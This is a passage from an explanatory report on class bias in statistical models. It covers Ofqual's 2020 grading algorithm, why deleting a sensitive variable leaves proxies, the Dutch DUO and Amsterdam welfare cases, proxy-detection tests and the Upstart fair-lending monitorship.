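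Ofqual expected the exemption to push up national results, since teachers tend to grade generously. It considered lowering the grades of pupils in large classes to compensate but decided to let the results rise. Those pupils would still be competing for university places with pupils who had kept a generous grade.

The exemption mattered most in subjects that few pupils take. In Latin, 72% of schools and colleges had a fully exempt class, compared with 9% in maths. The share of Latin grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, while in maths the difference was 0.4 points.

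The figures by type of school come from Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). An entry is one pupil taking one subject. The table shows the model's grades, including those left to teachers. Academies are state schools that local authorities do not run.

| Type of school or college | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change in points | Entries fully exempt | Teachers' grades lowered |
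|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-paying | 43.3% | 48.7% | +5.4 | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| Comprehensive | 19.5% | 22.1% | +2.7 | 5.4% | 41.2% |
| Academy | 23.1% | 25.4% | +2.3 | 4.4% | 39.7% |
| Further education college | 12.3% | 13.7% | +1.5 | 5.9% | 45.6% |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.3% | +1.3 | 1.9% | 39.1% |
| Sixth-form college | 21.9% | 22.0% | +0.2 | 0.6% | 39.8% |

Fee-paying schools gained the most at the top grades, and sixth-form colleges, which have large classes, gained almost nothing. Carl Cullinane of the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, told Tes (2020) that this could be because fee-paying schools have small classes or because they had more As to start with.

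The point about starting levels has some merit. Relative to their 2019 results, comprehensives gained slightly more than fee-paying schools (14% compared with 12%). But selective state schools also started with many As, and their share of As grew by less than 4%. They had few exempt classes, so small classes seem to explain the gap between them and fee-paying schools better than starting levels do.

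However, the full exemption can't explain the whole rise, because leaving out the fully exempt entries would lower the fee-paying schools' 2020 figure only from 48.7% to about 47.7%. Some of the remaining rise probably came from classes with blended grades. FFT Education Datalab (2020), which analyses school results, also thought small classes were the most likely cause, but noted that the pupils or their choice of subjects might have changed. It estimated that two-fifths of entries from fee-paying schools were in subjects with 15 or fewer pupils, but found about the same share in schools run by local authorities.

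The advantage was also limited to the top grades. The share at C or above rose by 2.9 percentage points in fee-paying schools and 3.4 in comprehensives.

### Was the model biased against poorer pupils?

Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that on results day Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's deputy chief regulator, said there had been "no bias in the model". Ofqual had tested the model by predicting the 2019 results and comparing the predictions with pupils' actual grades. The errors had little to do with how many of a school's pupils were poor. The largest effect was in GCSE history, where the model would give a school with ten percentage points more White pupils on free school meals 1.6 percentage points too many passes at grade 4 or above.

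But teachers had not submitted grades of this kind in 2019, so the test could not show what would happen when small classes kept their teachers' grades. A day after the results, Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020) reported that the regulator had not considered the model's built-in advantage for fee-paying schools.

Other critics, including those in Schools Week's *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020), looked at how far the model had lowered teachers' grades. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides pupils into three groups of roughly equal size by the deprivation score of their neighbourhood. At C or above, the model took 10.4 points off the teachers' figure for the poorest group and 8.3 off the figure for the richest. At A or above it took 10.4 off the poorest and 11.4 off the richest. The resulting gaps between the richest and poorest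 groups, in percentage points, were:

| Grade | Exams, 2019 | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Model's grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or above | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| C or above | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

The model hurt poorer pupils' chances of getting a C or above compared with their teachers' grades, but helped slightly compared with the previous year's exams. Ofqual preferred the comparison with exams. It cited research showing that teachers overestimate disadvantaged pupils' grades by more than other pupils'. If so, part of the larger cut to disadvantaged pupils' grades corrected that overestimate.

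The SES figures probably leave out most pupils at fee-paying schools, though. The three SES groups average about 25% at A or above, compared with 27.6% for all entries, so the pupils with no neighbourhood score must have done much better than the rest. An analysis without those pupils could find little change in the gap between rich and poor even if fee-paying schools had gained a great deal. The neighbourhood score is also an area average, so it is wrong for some families.

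Ofqual's *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020) reports that a later Ofqual study compared the 2020 results with those of 2018 and 2019 and found no systemic disadvantage by socioeconomic status. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020) reported that the model's grades would have followed the usual relationship between background and results more closely than the final grades did. By this standard, a model is unbiased if it reproduces the usual gap between rich and poor pupils. That is defensible for a regulator whose job was to keep grades comparable from year to year, but it doesn't account for pupils who would have done better in a real exam than their school's past results suggested. Nobody can count those pupils, because the exams never took place.

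On 17 August, four days after results day, Ofqual announced that pupils would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The teacher's grade became the final grade for 97.8% of A-level entries. Fee-paying schools' lead over comprehensives in the share of grades at A or above still grew, from 23.8 percentage points in 2019 to 26.6 under the model and then 27.7 with the final grades.

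## Why does deleting the variable not remove its effect?

When Earnest settled with Massachusetts, it agreed not to use the loan default rate of an applicant's college as an input. Many organisations similarly leave a sensitive attribute, or its known proxies, out of a model's inputs, a policy researchers call unawareness. The policy is cheap and easy to explain, and an organisation that adopts it can truthfully say that its model never receives the forbidden fact. But according to Tschantz, it "finds little favor in the research community". *Race-Aware Algorithms* observes that researchers disagree about how to define fairness but agree that withholding race or sex from a model won't prevent discriminatory effects.

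Deleting the variable can fail to remove its effect because other variables still indicate social class, and a model refitted without it may give those variables more weight.

### Other variables carry the same information

Redundant encoding is the presence of the same information in several variables, so that deleting one leaves it recoverable from the rest. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are high-class, which makes the odds that any one of them is high-class even, or 1 to 1. Suppose also that private schooling is 10 times as common among high-class applicants as among the others, an address in a certain postcode is 3 times as common, and a job with a certain employer is twice as common. For an applicant with all three, the odds are

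1 × 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 to 1

which is a probability of 60/61, or 98%. If the bank deletes the school, the odds fall to 6 to 1, and the probability is still 86%. If it deletes the postcode too, the employer alone gives 67%.

Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the clues are independent within each class. Among high-class applicants, for example, those who went to private school must be no more likely than the rest to live in that postcode. Real clues usually overlap, so deleting the school removes less information than it would if they were independent. Suppose the postcode multiplies the odds by only 1.5 when the bank already knows that the applicant went to private school. All three clues then give odds of 30 to 1, or 97%, while the postcode and employer alone still give 86%.

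A factor of 10 for private schooling is also high. Among English graduates, private schooling was 3.5 times as common for those with a graduate parent as for the rest. With a factor of 3.5, deleting the school would only reduce the probability from 95% to 86%.

The Wisconsin dropout data provide an example of redundancy. The school-and-district model did not use any pupil's family income, yet it kept most of the full model's improvement over chance.

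Banning a list of variables is therefore unlikely to be enough. Removing a university's name from a CV before a language model reads it is also unlikely to be enough if the other lines reveal the university.

### The remaining weights change

If class helps to predict the label, deleting it also changes how much the other variables count. Suppose an employer's staff ratings follow the formula

*Y* = 2*X* + 5*C*

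where *C* is 1 for high-class staff and 0 for everyone else, and *X* is 0, 1 or 2 for people who live in poor, middling or rich areas. Equal numbers live in each kind of area, and the share who are high-class is 10% in poor areas, 50% in middling ones and 90% in rich ones. Each step up in *X* raises that share by 0.4, so

*C* = 0.1 + 0.4*X* + *v*

where *v* is the part of a person's class that their area does not predict. Substituting this into the first formula gives

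*Y* = 2*X* + 5(0.1 + 0.4*X* + *v*) = 0.5 + 4*X* + 5*v*

A model without *C* can't predict *v*, so its best prediction is 0.5 + 4*X*. The weight on area has doubled from 2 to 4, although area itself matters no more than before. In general, if the weights on *X* and *C* are *β* and *γ*, and the slope of *C* on *X* is *δ*, deleting *C* changes the weight on *X* from *β* to *β* + *γδ*. Statisticians call the extra *γδ* omitted-variable bias. Tschantz describes something similar as a proxy substituting for its target, which happens when a model uses the proxy because the target is unavailable.

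The model now treats people as average members of their area. A high-class person in a poor area has a rating of 5, but the model predicts 0.5. Someone who isn't high-class but lives in a rich area has a rating of 4, and the model predicts 8.5. Deletion shrinks the average gap between the classes from 7.1 points to 4.3, so most of the gap remains.

### Fitting with class and predicting without it

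Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a remedy that uses the sensitive attribute to fit the model but not to tell people apart. The employer would first fit the model with class included, which gives the weights of 2 and 5. It would then make predictions with *C* set to its average, 0.5, for everyone:

*Ŷ* = 2*X* + 5 × 0.5 = 2*X* + 2.5

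Two people from the same area get the same prediction whatever their class, as they would if the employer had deleted class. But the weight on area stays at 2.

The table compares this remedy with deleting class alone and with deleting both class and area. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Area and class | Actual rating | Class deleted | Class set to average | Class and area deleted |
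|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor area, not high-class | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Poor area, high-class | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Middling area, not high-class | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Middling area, high-class | 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rich area, not high-class | 4 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Rich area, high-class | 9 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Average gap between classes | 7.1 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Typical error | 0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

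Pope and Sydnor's method removes both the direct effect of class and the extra weight that area gets as a proxy for class. This reduces accuracy somewhat, but less than banning area outright, which is the comparison they emphasise.

The remaining gap of 2.1 points exists because high-class staff live in richer areas more often, and people in richer areas get higher ratings even within the same class. Whether that is acceptable depends on why they get higher ratings. If managers simply prefer people from richer areas, the weight of 2 reflects that prejudice, and the method preserves it.

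The method also suits some decisions better than others. An employer might reasonably want predictions that ignore the direct effect of class. A school deciding which pupils to help probably wouldn't, because poverty itself may make a pupil more likely to drop out, and setting it to the average for every pupil would then understate the risk for poor pupils.

The biggest obstacle to using the method for class is that it needs a record of class for the people in the training data, which organisations seldom have. An inaccurate record doesn't help much. Suppose the employer's record of class is wrong for a random one in five people, which is roughly the error rate when free school meals are used to classify children as poor or not poor. The fitted weight on area would then be about 3.5, much closer to the 4 that results from deletion than to the correct 2, because area still helps to predict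 the actual class of people whose record is wrong.

Several legal scholars favour this kind of approach for race and other protected characteristics. Prince and Schwarcz propose, among other things, requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* proposes two such corrections for the models that courts use to predict defendants' behaviour. One follows Pope and Sydnor, and the other fits the model on White defendants only and applies it to everyone. The employer could likewise fit its model on high-class staff alone, which would again give area a weight of 2, because class doesn't vary within that group.

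### The case against using background as a predictor

Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues argue in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* that models for identifying pupils at risk of dropping out should usually leave out demographic variables such as race, sex, homelessness and eligibility for free or reduced-price meals.

Their main concern is whether a prediction helps a teacher to act. A school can do something about frequent absence, but it can't change a pupil's race and can seldom find a family a home. A model that includes homelessness may put less weight on attendance, so the school learns less about what it could change. The prediction may also fail to reflect progress, because a homeless pupil who starts to do well is still homeless, and the model still adds that to their risk score. A pupil from a wealthy family who is failing classes may be rated as low risk.

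The argument about attendance depends on the kind of model. An algorithm that picks the best of several overlapping variables could well keep homelessness and drop attendance. In an ordinary regression, though, leaving out homelessness would inflate the weight on attendance, just as leaving out class inflated the weight on area. The school would then overestimate the benefit of getting pupils to attend.

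Baker and colleagues also worry about biased labels. They describe a 2013 study in which Wolff and colleagues predicted course grades more accurately by including a demographic variable, which the researchers later said was race. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged group tended to get lower final grades. Baker and colleagues think the instructors' bias explains this. If so, warning those instructors that these students were at risk would hardly solve the problem and might confirm their prejudice.

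Yu and colleagues, quoted by Baker and colleagues, would include such variables even when they don't improve accuracy, because a model without them can hide structural inequality and amount to a "colorblind" defence of the status quo. Baker and colleagues reply that putting race in the model can backfire too, since a teacher who sees it listed as a risk factor may blame the pupil's culture instead of the school.

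But they would not delete everything that correlates with background. They distinguish proxies from mediating variables, which background affects but which also influence the outcome. Absence is a mediating variable if poverty causes pupils to miss school and missing school makes any pupil more likely to drop out. Their example of a pure proxy is the cheese that the US government once gave to poor families. If every poor family received it and nobody else did, a model that used receipt of the cheese instead of poverty would make the same predictions. Many real variables, including a person's school, mix the two.

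Most of these objections don't apply to Pope and Sydnor's method, because it never uses a pupil's own background to make the prediction. Baker and colleagues also want schools to keep the data, and recommend using it to check whether a model is equally accurate for different groups. An organisation that practises unawareness by never collecting the data can't make that check.

### Student grants in the Netherlands

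The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, never used migration background as an input to its fraud checks, but it disproportionately checked students with a non-European background. DUO pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk score to help decide whose address to check. Erasmus Magazine's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused* reports that DUO initially said origin played no role, because the algorithm didn't contain that information.

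Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

score = *R*₁ × (*R*₂ + *R*₃)

*R*₁ depends on the type of education, from 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses to 0.8 for university. *R*₂ depends on the student's age and distance from their parents. *R*₃ adds up to 30 points for some students, based on their age and when they left home. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. These are the scores for students aged 21 or 22 with no extra points:

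| Distance from parents | Vocational, levels 1–2 | Vocational, levels 3–4 | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 126 | 116 | 105 | 84 |
| 2–5 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 5–10 km | 66 | 61 | 55 | 44 |
| 10–20 km | 36 | 33 | 30 | 24 |
| Over 50 km | 18 | 17 | 15 | 12 |

At a distance of 5 to 10 km, the formula rated vocational students as high risk but not the others. Education is part of most measures of class, so the formula scored students directly on something close to class. But the audits measured only migration background, so they can't show how much the formula harmed poorer students.

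Holstege and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find the problem without knowing any student's origin. They used an algorithm to sort 214,599 students from 2014 into groups by the formula's three main inputs, looking for groups with very different rates of high-risk labels. They then used national statistics to estimate how many students in each group had a non-European background.

| Group | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
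|---|---|---|---|
| All at university, typically far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

These figures imply that even if origin made no difference within each group, about 28% of students with a non-European background would have been labelled high risk, compared with 18% of the rest. The real disparity was larger. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), using data from the national statistics office, reports that students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch descent to be labelled high risk by the algorithm.

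Investigators widened the gap further. After looking at students' social media and who else lived at the address, they selected students with a migration background for home visits 6.2 times as often as others. Within the low-risk group, the ratio was 1.8. The statistics office couldn't tell whether prejudice was the cause, because instructions such as not visiting student housing could have had a similar effect. Either way, correcting the algorithm would have solved only part of the problem.

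The disparity doesn't by itself show that the score was inaccurate. DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the students in the audit, so Holstege and colleagues couldn't check how well the score predicted misuse among the rest. They point out that the formula still lacked a justification. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

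Deleting the type of education from the formula would have helped some students. People had set the weights, so the points for distance would not have risen to compensate. A 22-year-old vocational student living 5 to 10 km from their parents would have scored 55 and would not have been labelled high-risk. But one living within 5 km would still have scored at least 65, and students who lived near their parents were also more likely to have a non-European background.

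### Welfare checks in Amsterdam

Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, used 15 characteristics of each applicant. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025. The city left out suspect variables such as nationality and postcode, but in tests the model still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The city then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others, until the difference had largely gone.

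Amsterdam abandoned the project after a trial on new applications showed bias again, this time in the other direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often, and women more often than men.

Reweighting balances a model's errors on past cases, and that balance may not last when the applicants change. Chance could also explain part of the result, since a pilot covers far fewer people than a full system would. The city could discover either bias only because it knew applicants' nationality and sex, which it had kept from the model.

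### When deletion works, and what it costs

If the other inputs are unrelated to class, *δ* is zero and deleting the class variable removes its effect completely. In the employer's case, the gap between the classes would disappear and the typical error would be 2.5 points. Institutional records are unlikely to meet this condition, because most useful variables in them correlate with class at least a little.

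If *γ* is zero, class adds no predictive information beyond the other inputs, so deleting it leaves the predictions unchanged. Any gap between classes that comes through those inputs will remain.

Deletion is more useful when people set the weights by hand and there are few inputs, as on Earnest's first scorecard. Removing the cohort default rate from such a scorecard ends the penalty for attending a college with many defaulters, and the other weights stay the same until somebody changes them. If the only objection is that nobody should be penalized for their classmates' defaults, deletion resolves it, regardless of how the gap between groups changes. Similarly, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes a causal standard that prohibits only influence passing through a named proxy, so leaving out that proxy satisfies it.

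Deletion can also widen a gap. In a simulation based on real mortgage data, *Big Data and Discrimination* finds that restricting a lender's inputs can have little effect on disparities and can even increase price differences. This can happen when the deleted variable was helping the disadvantaged group. Suppose private tutoring has inflated the grades of high-class applicants to a university, so that later results follow *Y* = 2*X* − *C*, where *X* is now grades. Deleting class removes the information the university needs to correct for the tutoring. If grades are related to class as area was for the employer, the weight on grades falls from 2 to 1.6, but the average gap in predictions widens from 1.1 points to 1.7.

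Removing demographic variables affects accuracy differently across studies. Baker and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which models of college grades performed substantially better with race included. In a 2020 study by Yu and colleagues, models of course grades and averages performed substantially worse with demographic variables, and in a 2021 study of college dropout the same variables made no significant difference. Baker and colleagues suggest the results may differ partly because Yu and colleagues had many more non-demographic variables.

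If that is right, deleting the class variable reduces accuracy only slightly, partly because the other variables already contain much of the same information. A model that is just as accurate after an organisation deletes the variable may still be using class through the other variables, so the result doesn't show that class never mattered to the predictions.

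## Can tests find a class proxy inside a model?

An organisation that has deleted class and its obvious proxies can test whether the remaining inputs still reveal class, and whether its model uses that information. The simplest test is to predict class from each input alone, and a stronger one is to predict it from all the inputs together. The strongest is to search inside the model for a part that both varies with class and affects the output.

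### Testing inputs alone and together

One measure of how well a quantity *P* tracks an attribute *Z* is their squared correlation:

Asc(*P*, *Z*) = Cov(*P*, *Z*)² / [Var(*P*) Var(*Z*)]

Squared correlation runs from 0, for no straight-line relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, call this measure association and advise against tolerating values much above 0.05, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22.

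Inputs that are each below this limit can exceed it when combined. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from eight towns, whose average monthly rents run from £700 to £2,100 in steps of £200. In every town, half the applicants are high-class and pay £100 more than the town's average, and the other half pay £100 less. The lender records each applicant's rent, the town's average rent and whether the applicant has missed a payment, which is unrelated to class in this example.

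| Quantity | Association with class | Best guess of class is right |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0 | 50% |
| Town's average rent | 0 | 50% |
| Applicant's rent | 0.045 | 56% |
| Applicant's rent minus town's average | 1 | 100% |

A rent of £800 could belong to a high-class applicant in the cheapest town or to an applicant from a lower class in the next cheapest, so rent alone is a poor predictor of class. An auditor who checked the three inputs one at a time would pass them all, but would find the proxy by training a second model to predict class from all three together.

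But the inputs would fail this test even if the lender's model ignored both rents and used only missed payments. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* that with enough inputs one can expect to predict any protected class, so banning such sets of inputs would rule out most machine-learned models.

Passing the all-inputs test is more informative. A model calculates everything inside it from its inputs, so no internal quantity can carry more information about class than the inputs do together. If no method could predict class from the inputs, the model could not contain a hidden proxy. But an auditor tries only a few methods, and another might succeed.

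### Looking inside the model

Datta and colleagues treat a model as a program that an auditor can split in two. One part, *p*₁, calculates an intermediate value from the inputs, and the rest, *p*₂, uses that value and the inputs to produce the output. They measure the association between the intermediate value *P* and the attribute *Z* as

*d*(*P*, *Z*) = 1 − [H(*P* | *Z*) + H(*Z* | *P*)] / H(*P*, *Z*)

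Here H(*P* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about *P* that remains for someone who knows *Z*, and H(*P*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about *P* and *Z* together. The measure is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent.

A full postcode may reveal class, but class doesn't reveal the postcode. Because the measure counts both directions, the full postcode has a low association with class. If the model sorts postcodes into rich and poor areas, the result can have a much higher association. This helps separate the model's use of the postcode from the postcode itself.

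Influence is the chance that changing the intermediate value changes the output:

*ι* = Pr[*p*₂(*X*, *p*₁(*X*)) ≠ *p*₂(*X*, *p*₁(*X*′))]

where *X* and *X*′ are the inputs of two people picked at random. The auditor keeps one person's file, swaps in the intermediate value from the other's, and counts how often the decision changes. A model has (*ε*, *δ*)-proxy use if some part of it has an association of at least *ε* and an influence of at least *δ*.

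Testing the steps inside a model can expose a proxy that comparing outcomes would miss. In an example from Datta and colleagues, a bank accepts applicants from mostly white zip codes if they show high interest in a loan, and applicants from mostly Black zip codes if they show low interest. If interest is unrelated to race and half of all applicants show high interest, the bank accepts half of each group. But the Black applicants it accepts are the ones least likely to take the loan. Inside the model, the step that checks the type of zip code has an association of 1 with race, assuming zip code predicts race perfectly. If half the applicants live in each type of area, that step's influence on the model's decisions is 0.5.

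Datta and colleagues also tried the method on the records of about 48,000 people. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict who earned more than $50,000. The tree's first question was about relationship status, which reveals many people's gender because the values include "husband" and "wife". Their software can repair such a model by replacing part of it with a constant, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

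They let a human judge decide which proxies are unacceptable. A decision tree they trained on Japanese credit records first split applicants by whether they were jobless. Joblessness was weakly associated with gender, but a lender could have a good reason to ask about it.

The method requires access to the model's code, and its results depend on how that code is written. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based purely on what a model computes can satisfy four properties they consider natural, so they examine the model's code. A programmer could therefore hide a proxy by writing the same model differently. Their search can also miss many weak proxies that matter only together, and it would be too slow to be practical for a large neural network.

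### A faster search for linear models

Yeom and colleagues adapted the idea to linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum, *Ŷ* = *β*₁*X*₁ + … + *β*ₙ*X*ₙ. They define a component of the model as any sum

*P* = *α*₁*β*₁*X*₁ + … + *α*ₙ*β*ₙ*X*ₙ

in which every *α* is between 0 and 1. A component can therefore contain all, some or none of each term. Its association with *Z* is the squared correlation, and its influence is Var(*P*)/Var(*Ŷ*).

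Suppose the lender in the rent example scores applicants by taking their rent, subtracting the town's average rent, and then adding 200 if they have never missed a payment or subtracting 200 if they have. Half of the applicants have missed one. The component "rent minus average" has an association of 1 with class. Its variance is 10,000 and the whole score's is 50,000, so its influence is 0.2. Rent alone has an influence of 4.4, because subtracting the town's average cancels most of rent's variation in the final score.

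Yeom and colleagues find proxies by searching for the most influential component whose association is at least *ε*. An approximate version of the search never misses a proxy but can flag components that aren't proxies. On their data, the search took less than a second.

Researchers trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, many of them socioeconomic. No single input had an association above 0.73 with racial make-up, but a component built from 58 inputs reached 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34 on the model's predictions. Exempting any one input as legitimate made little difference, because the others could replace it. These figures describe whole communities, and the same inputs would probably reveal much less about individuals.

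The search found only weak proxies in an imitation of the model Chicago police used to predict who would be involved in a shooting. No component had both an association of 0.04 or more and an influence above 0.05. The imitation explained about 80% of the variation in the real model's scores, so the real model might contain a proxy that the search missed.

### Upstart and its colleges

The most detailed public tests of a working lender's model concern Upstart, the company where Sharma works. Banks use Upstart's online platform to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. Its model predicts whether each borrower will default or repay early, partly from information about their education. Upstart's software then calculates an interest rate and rejects applicants whose rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum.

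Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) describes how the monitorship began. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart applicants who had attended colleges that mainly serve minority students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Five senators wrote to the company, and that December Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor.

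Upstart had already changed how it used education. It had been grouping colleges by their incoming students' average scores on the SAT and ACT entrance tests, an approach similar to Earnest's use of college default rates. It now grouped them by their graduates' income, with an adjustment for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of those colleges earned $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earned $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earned $44,000 would be 10% above its group's average, so the model would treat it like a college in the other group whose graduates earned $55,000.

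The adjustment doesn't help a college with mostly poor White students. Graduates' income may be a closer proxy for class than entrance scores were, because income is part of class. The monitor didn't test the effect of the changes.

### What the monitor's tests found

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) covers race and national origin, and its 2022 report of the same title covers sex and age. Relman Colfax, the monitor, tried to predict each attribute from all of Upstart's inputs and compared the results with guesses based only on group sizes. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of people assigned to a group who belong to it with the share of the group's members who are correctly assigned to it. A perfect score is 1.

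| Method | Race and national origin | Sex | Aged 62 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from group sizes | 0.434 | 0.649 | 0.062 |
| Linear model, all inputs | 0.495 | 0.748 | 0.557 |
| Random forest (many decision trees), all inputs | 0.480 | 0.694 | 0.538 |

The monitor judged the gains for race and sex too small to matter in practice. It also gave each input an "information value". For two groups, the usual formula is

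IV = Σ (*pₖ* − *qₖ*) ln(*pₖ*/*qₖ*)

where *pₖ* and *qₖ* are the shares of each group with value *k*. The monitor would have investigated any input above 0.3, but for race none reached 0.1.

That cutoff is lenient. Jerrim reports that 14% of English graduates with a graduate parent went to private school, compared with 4% of those without one. At those rates, private schooling has an information value of only about 0.14, so this test would not flag it as a proxy for parents' education.

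The monitor concluded that no single input was likely to be a proxy for race, but couldn't rule out combinations formed inside Upstart's model. The all-inputs test offers some reassurance about those combinations, because the random forest can form combinations too. But it did worse than the linear model, so it may have missed some that Upstart's model could find. The monitor also had to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates would make real proxies harder to detect.

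The inputs did predict age well, so the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on those 62 or over, with and without the inputs that best predicted age. If these inputs helped only by separating old from young, removing them should make no difference within either group. Removing them had a small but statistically significant effect in at least one group, so the monitor concluded that they were not solely proxies for age.

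This resembles Prince and Schwarcz's idea of holding the attribute fixed, but it holds age fixed only roughly. The younger group includes both 25-year-olds and 61-year-olds, and an input could still be useful because it tells them apart. An auditor who split borrowers into high and low class would have the same problem.

The monitor did find a gap in approvals. The approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for White applicants, which was the monitor's threshold for a gap large enough to matter. The public reports don't give the exact figure. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced some disparities in interest rates, but these were too small to meet the monitor's threshold.

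The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) quotes an Upstart executive as saying the monitor had "confirmed" that the model led to no pricing disparities and had no variables that implicate race. Both claims go further than the monitor's findings.

### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

US law, as the monitor described it, can require a lender to replace a model that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same business need. The monitor looked for one by retraining the model many times with different sets of inputs and different settings, recording the accuracy and the approval gaps each time. It examined two candidates closely:

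| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score (higher is worse) | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models would have approved more Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every tested group's approval ratio to at least 0.90. Model 2 predicted defaults about as well as the original. The profit figures are based on the assumption that the original model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false.

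The monitor favoured Model 2 because its extra error was 4.8 points, less than the 10-point standard error of the original model's average score. The monitor reasoned that if Upstart was willing to use a model whose error might turn out 10 points higher by chance, it could hardly call a 4.8-point difference unacceptable. Upstart updated its model before this work was finished, so the monitor recommended the method instead of Model 2 itself.

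Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but rejected this one. Upstart instead compares the two models' errors on the same loans. Suppose the original model has error scores of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five samples, and the alternative is 5 points worse on each. The monitor would accept the alternative because 5 points is less than the standard error of the original's average, which is about 7. Upstart would see that the alternative is worse on every sample and could reject it.

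Upstart's method is the better way to tell whether one model is more accurate, because it tests both models on the same easy and hard loans. But a consistent difference can still be too small to matter, and Upstart itself usually wants an improvement of at least one point before it updates its model.

The monitor's allowance also has a problem, because it depends on the amount of testing. The monitor calculated that using 15 samples instead of five would shrink the allowance from 10 points to about 5, even though Upstart's business would be the same. Model 2 would then have barely passed. A fixed limit would avoid this problem, and some lenders already accept a loss of up to 5% on their chosen measure of accuracy.

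The monitor also compared a simplified version of the model with a less discriminatory alternative. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as the training data but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences in testing may not last, although the monitor had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs, which could have made it look better than it was.

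Upstart argued that investors supply its capital because its predictions are accurate. The monitor replied that a model trained to do well on one measure will usually outperform its alternatives on that measure, so a lender that requires an alternative to be equally accurate will rarely adopt one. They never agreed, and the monitorship ended in March 2024.

### Running the tests for class

The monitor did not test for class. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, one of the laws it applied, protects people who receive public assistance, and of the groups the Act protects, this is the closest to a class. The monitor had no reliable way to estimate who received public assistance, so it left this group out.

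Some of the tests would suit class quite well. Yeom and colleagues' measure works for any numerical attribute, so an auditor could use a scale of parental income without choosing a cutoff between high and low. But every test requires data on class, and lenders have little of it beyond an applicant's own income and job.

Estimating class from addresses, much as the monitor estimated race, would introduce the errors that Jerrim found in area measures. It would also make any input that tracks location look like a strong proxy for class, simply because the auditor had used location to estimate class.

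A better option is to survey a sample of borrowers about their parents' occupations, since the tests don't need an answer from everyone. Some answers would still be wrong. If half the sample is high-class and one in five people, at random, is put in the wrong group, the measured association is only 36% of the true one. "Rent minus average" would fall from 1 to 0.36 and still fail the test, but a component with a true association of 0.13 would fall below a limit of 0.05 and pass. An auditor who knew the error rate could correct for this by lowering the limit to 0.018.

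## What do causal definitions of fairness require?

Causal definitions of fairness depend on how class influences a decision, so applying one requires a causal graph and a judgement about which routes through it are acceptable. Grades, for example, may track class because rich parents hire tutors, because their children go to better schools, or both. Tests like those on Upstart's lending model, which measured how closely its inputs track race, sex and age, can't show why an input tracks an attribute.

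### An admissions graph

Suppose a university scores its applicants. Class influences an applicant's school, postcode and grades, and school also influences grades. Class can then reach the score by four routes:

- class → school → score
- class → postcode → score
- class → grades → score
- class → school → grades → score

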